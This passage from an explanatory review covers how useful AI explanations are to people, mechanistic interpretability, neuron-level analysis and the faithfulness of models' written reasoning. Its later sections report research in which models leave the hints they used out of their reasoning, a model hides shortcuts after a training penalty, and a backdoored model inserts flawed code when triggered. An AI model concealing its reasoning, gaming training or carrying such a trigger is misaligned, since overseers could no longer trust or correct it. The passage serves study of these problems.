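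In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies using a stricter comparison. They compared people working with AI against the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They report the difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, *g* was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both explanations and the correct answer after each case, *g* was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48).

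Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when to rely on the AI, but the evidence is tentative. The second interval includes zero, and only ten of the studies gave feedback. None of those ten varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Results in medicine are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, but some of those studies introduced predictions and explanations together. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included heatmaps, and the predictions alone might have produced much of that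 gain.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that separated the two effects. Clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had advanced from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced the average error slightly further, but not significantly. Explanations helped some clinicians and made others less accurate. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted all its estimates.

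Large experiments have found benefits too. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* that explanations improved people's performance at classifying radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The 4,302 participants saw no AI input, a prediction alone or a prediction with an explanation.

Results may differ this much partly because an explanation helps only if it tells people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped because they added little to what people could work out themselves. Fidelity doesn't measure this, since a perfectly faithful explanation can repeat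 what its reader already knows.

People's own ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by language models made people trust an AI system more and feel they understood it better. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations designed to persuade did not improve decisions. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

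If feedback makes explanations useful, the engineer is well placed to benefit, because an engineer can edit a photograph and see within seconds whether an explanation was right. A loan applicant may wait months for a new decision, so before using its letters, the bank should test them by asking readers which changes would get the loan approved and checking their answers against the model.

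## Do the definitions and properties still work for large language models?

People can explain a large language model by studying its internal computation or by reading the reasons it writes for its answers. The five properties still show how these approaches differ, but several need new definitions for explanations written in prose. In language-model research, "interpretability" now often means working out what happens inside a trained network, which would count as post-hoc explanation under older definitions.

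### How "interpretability" came to mean looking inside

Rudin, like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, ties interpretability to a model's design. By that standard, a large language model is not interpretable. In the usual classification, which Mumuni and Mumuni follow, studying its parts after training is post-hoc explanation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead use "interpretability" to mean the activity of trying to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act in a particular way. They use a separate term, "interpretability-by-design", for networks with built-in restrictions that make them easier to follow, such as having few active connections. This second term is closer to Rudin's sense of interpretability.

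The usual name for the study of internals is mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits in image-recognition networks from heatmaps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Olah's group then turned to language models, whose internals other researchers had been studying since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of the term in use, which give different verdicts on the same work:

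| Sense | What counts | A circuit tested by experiment | A classifier that reads a topic from activations | SHAP scores from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that formed around the term | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors |
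| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One of their examples of the narrow technical sense explains how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some of its attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, find a previous "A", and others pick up whatever came after it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This explanation would not meet that definition, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

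Later definitions have mostly returned to the narrow technical sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to be falsifiable, to describe real parts of the network and to trace the causal steps between them. The explanation must also be about the model itself, not the wider system, which includes the software that picks each word and feeds it back in. This definition therefore excludes reading a model's written reasoning.

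Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, count work as mechanistic only if it studies a model's internals and establishes causes by intervening. Using a classifier to read a topic from a model's activations does not qualify on its own, because it shows only that the information is there. The work becomes mechanistic when researchers also alter those activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

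### Features and circuits as explanations

Analyzing a model's internals requires parts that a person can describe. Individual neurons, the units in a network's layers, seemed unsuitable because many are active on inputs that have nothing obvious in common. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and looked for better units.

The most common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the activations at one point in a model as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Each item is called a feature, and researchers label it by examining the passages in which it is most active. A feature might respond to mentions of a city or to flattering language. A circuit connects features, attention heads or other parts into a graph that accounts for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues see an early precedent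 in the finite state machines that researchers extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s.

A sparse autoencoder is itself a kind of surrogate, except that it imitates activations instead of outputs. Researchers can therefore measure how much it misses:

unexplained variance = average squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the original activations

If the error is 2 and the variance is 20, the features leave 10% of the variation unexplained. Any circuit built from those features will also leave out whatever the model does with that 10%.

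Internal analysis is the most translucent approach, but it is much less portable than LIME or a surrogate tree. It needs the model's weights, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one model doesn't fit another. Even on the same model, training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features. The analysis takes researchers' time as well as computation. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word), and Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to summarise behaviour that develops over a long answer.

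Its expressive power is harder to judge. A labelled graph is easy to read, but Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some meaningful computations have no faithful description in human language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at once and that the model combines them by addition.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence against a related assumption, that each direction in a model's activations stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single set of numbers that made a language model do four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In another test, two sets of numbers each made the model do a different task, but adding their sum made it do an unrelated one. Hewitt set out to find such cases, so they show that models can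 respond this way but not how often they do in normal use.

### Testing a circuit by switching parts off

The fidelity of a circuit depends on what happens when researchers interfere with it. Barez and colleagues recommend several scores, including these two:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit switched off / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else switched off / normal performance

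The three-unit network from earlier shows how they work. Its first unit is active only when A2 is 1 and A3 is 0, and its second only when A2 is 0 and A3 is 1. The output unit subtracts both from A1. Suppose the behaviour to explain is that the network returns 0 when A1 is 1 and A2 differs from A3. Performance can then be 1 minus the average output over the two such cases. The test does not change the output unit.

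1. Normally, the output is 0 in both cases, so performance is 1.
2. With the first unit held at 0, the output rises to 1 when A2 is 1 and A3 is 0. In the other case, the second unit still works and the output stays at 0. Performance is 0.5, so the first unit's necessity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. With the first unit working and the second held at 0, the output is wrong only in the other case. Performance is again 0.5, so the first unit's sufficiency is 0.5.
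4. With both units held at 0, the output is 1 in both cases and performance is 0. The necessity of the pair is therefore 1. Its sufficiency is also 1, because there is nothing else to switch off.

The scores correctly show that the two units produce the output together, but they depend on what "switched off" means. If researchers instead hold each unit at its average value over all inputs, 0.25, the output is 0.5 in both cases and the pair's necessity falls from 1 to 0.5.

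Backup parts can also lower a part's necessity score. If the network had an exact copy of the first unit, switching off the original would change nothing, so its necessity would be 0, although its sufficiency would still be 0.5. Similarly, other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing one. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of randomly chosen parts of the same size, and checking whether the intervention also damages unrelated behaviour.

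A circuit can pass all these tests and still be described wrongly, because the tests evaluate its parts, not the researcher's description of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask whether each intermediate step in the explanation matches the activations at the corresponding step in the model. They call this match explanatory faithfulness, and distinguish it from producing the same outputs as the model.

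How closely an explanation must match a network's steps depends on the level of detail required. The formula A1 × (1 − (A2 − A3)²) always gives the same output as the three-unit network. Its squared difference also always equals the sum of the network's first two units, because the square and the sum are both 1 when A2 and A3 differ and 0 when they match. At that level, the formula describes the network's steps correctly. It fails only if the explanation must show what each unit does.

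### Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Several research groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of learned features. If so, neurons could provide a similarly short explanation without a second network to learn the features.

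In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a broader claim. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

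These two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much neurons have improved. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Many apparently unrelated functions of a neuron have a shared history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

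Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a different Qwen model, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model could use these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage.

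That accuracy is for distinguishing suitable passages from random text, which is fairly easy. A description that said only "ships" might do well for the Titanic neuron because few random passages mention ships. A harder test replaced strong activations with values simulated from the description. This reversed 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible simulation could have. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

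Work at Anthropic instead examined what each neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

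This finding differs from Cammarata's because a neuron that contributed two unrelated concepts at different times would pass the test for adding two concepts "at once" but still serve two functions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a person who understood each neuron would still have to piece together what many of them do.

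*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a pseudonymous writer, is mainly about how many neurons that involves. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the 7.8% of neurons they kept came to 320 in each layer for a single token.

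So the neurons of large models may be easier to understand individually, while a full account of any one output gets longer. In Lipton's terms, the models would be closer to decomposable but no closer to simulatable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another open question, which is whether these techniques work on the leading labs' closed models.

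If neurons are good enough units, internal analysis takes less computation and is easier to apply to other models, because every model of this type already has neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons without extra training to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained tools.

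### The reasons a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, is very different from a circuit on the five properties:

| Property | Features and circuits | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive power | Labelled parts and the links between them | Anything that prose can state, including claims too vague to test |
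| Translucency | High | None needed; a reader sees only text |
| Portability | Needs weights, and learned features need new training for each model | Any model that writes reasons, if the provider shows them |
| Algorithmic complexity | Training, many experiments and researchers' time | The cost of generating the text |
| Fidelity | Tested by altering internal parts; often incomplete | Varies with the task and with how developers trained the model |

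Anthropic researchers tested the fidelity of such text in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

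This design is strong because the two versions of a question differ only in the hint. If the answer regularly follows the hint, researchers know that the hint affected it, and an explanation that never mentions the hint leaves out a cause. But a hint on a multiple-choice question can change the answer without any written steps, so the result may not extend to problems that a model can't solve without working through them in writing. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

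A more recent case shows that training can change how much the reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have made the training look much more effective than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

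Omissions don't have to come from a penalty. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found internal reasoning in language models that doesn't appear in their output. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, averaged over many prompts. The method uses this estimate to translate the activations into words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

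The Jacobian lens combines the two kinds of account, since it looks inside the model but produces words. An investigator could compare those words with the written reasoning and look for anything missing. However, as Barez and colleagues explain, the lens works one token at a time, so an output of "photo" could refer to photography or photoperiodism. It is also most informative in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

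### Why stated reasoning is still useful evidence

Written reasoning can help a language model reach its answer. The model produces each token with a fixed number of layers, but it can read what it has already written. When adding up twenty months of loan payments, for example, it may use the running total in the text for the next step. Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so they deserve less trust.

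Researchers can test whether a written step matters by changing it and letting the model continue. For example, if they change a running total and the final total changes to match, the model used that step. If the final total stays the same, the step may have been unnecessary, or the model may have recovered from the error.

Even incomplete reasoning can reveal a recurring fault. If a model relies on an improper hint in ten separate cases, and each time has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. With a 2% chance each time, it is about 18%. Both figures assume that the omissions are independent, which would be wrong if training had discouraged the model from mentioning that kind of hint at all.

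Engineers therefore have a good lead to check when a model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, but they learn much less when it doesn't. How much less depends on how often the model mentions the shortcuts it uses, which engineers have to measure.

Analysing a model's internals can reveal things its text leaves out, but doesn't always explain them fully. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Simple classifiers using the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This was a useful warning, but it didn't show how the model produced the flaws or how to remove them.

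### What has to change in the five properties

Expressive power no longer distinguishes methods well when the explanation is prose, because prose can state anything. It is more useful to check whether the explanation's claims are specific enough to test. A reader told that "the applicant has under three years of credit history, which counts against them" can predict that a longer history would help the applicant, but can predict almost nothing from "the application presents an elevated risk profile."

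Translucency also becomes ambiguous. A person who reads a model's reasoning doesn't look inside the model, but the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so the text might reflect the network's internal state. The definition of translucency should cover only what the person or tool examines. Whether the text reflects the internal state is a question of fidelity, which takes an experiment to answer. Readers also need to know whether they have the original reasoning or a summary, since some providers have shown customers only a summary. Information missing from a summary could have been absent from the original reasoning or left out during summarization.

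Portability depends less on the type of model than on whether the provider's interface returns the model's reasoning, output probabilities or activations. The provider can also change what the interface returns or replace the model. The Google case suggests that a change in training can alter the fidelity of stated reasoning even if the type of model stays the same. Reports of a mention rate should therefore give the model's name and version.

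Algorithmic complexity has to include the work of checking an explanation as well as producing it. A model can state its reasons with little computation, but if it mentions a hint it used about 25% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 cases in which it used the hint. Finding those cases takes more queries. Barez and colleagues' framework for judging internal analysis has five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The resources required aren't one of them, though they warn that measuring all five may take too many resources for large studies.

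Fidelity needs the largest change, because a written explanation produces no outputs to compare with the model's. A claim of fidelity also has to specify whether the explanation is of the network or the whole system. A customer using an interface interacts with the whole system, including any filters and hidden instructions, so a true explanation of the network alone could still be wrong about the system's answer. An explanation can also give true reasons but omit others, so its accuracy and completeness need separate tests.

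Suppose a bank uses a language model through such an interface, and the model recommends refusing an applicant because of a short credit history. Its answers vary between runs, so the bank submits the application 50 times and gets 45 refusals. When the bank changes only the credit history, to six years, it gets 10 refusals, so the stated reason does affect the recommendation. The bank then restores the original history and changes only the postcode, which the model's reasoning never mentioned, and refusals fall from 45 to 20. The explanation was accurate about the credit history but badly incomplete, and the bank could find this out without access to the model's weights.
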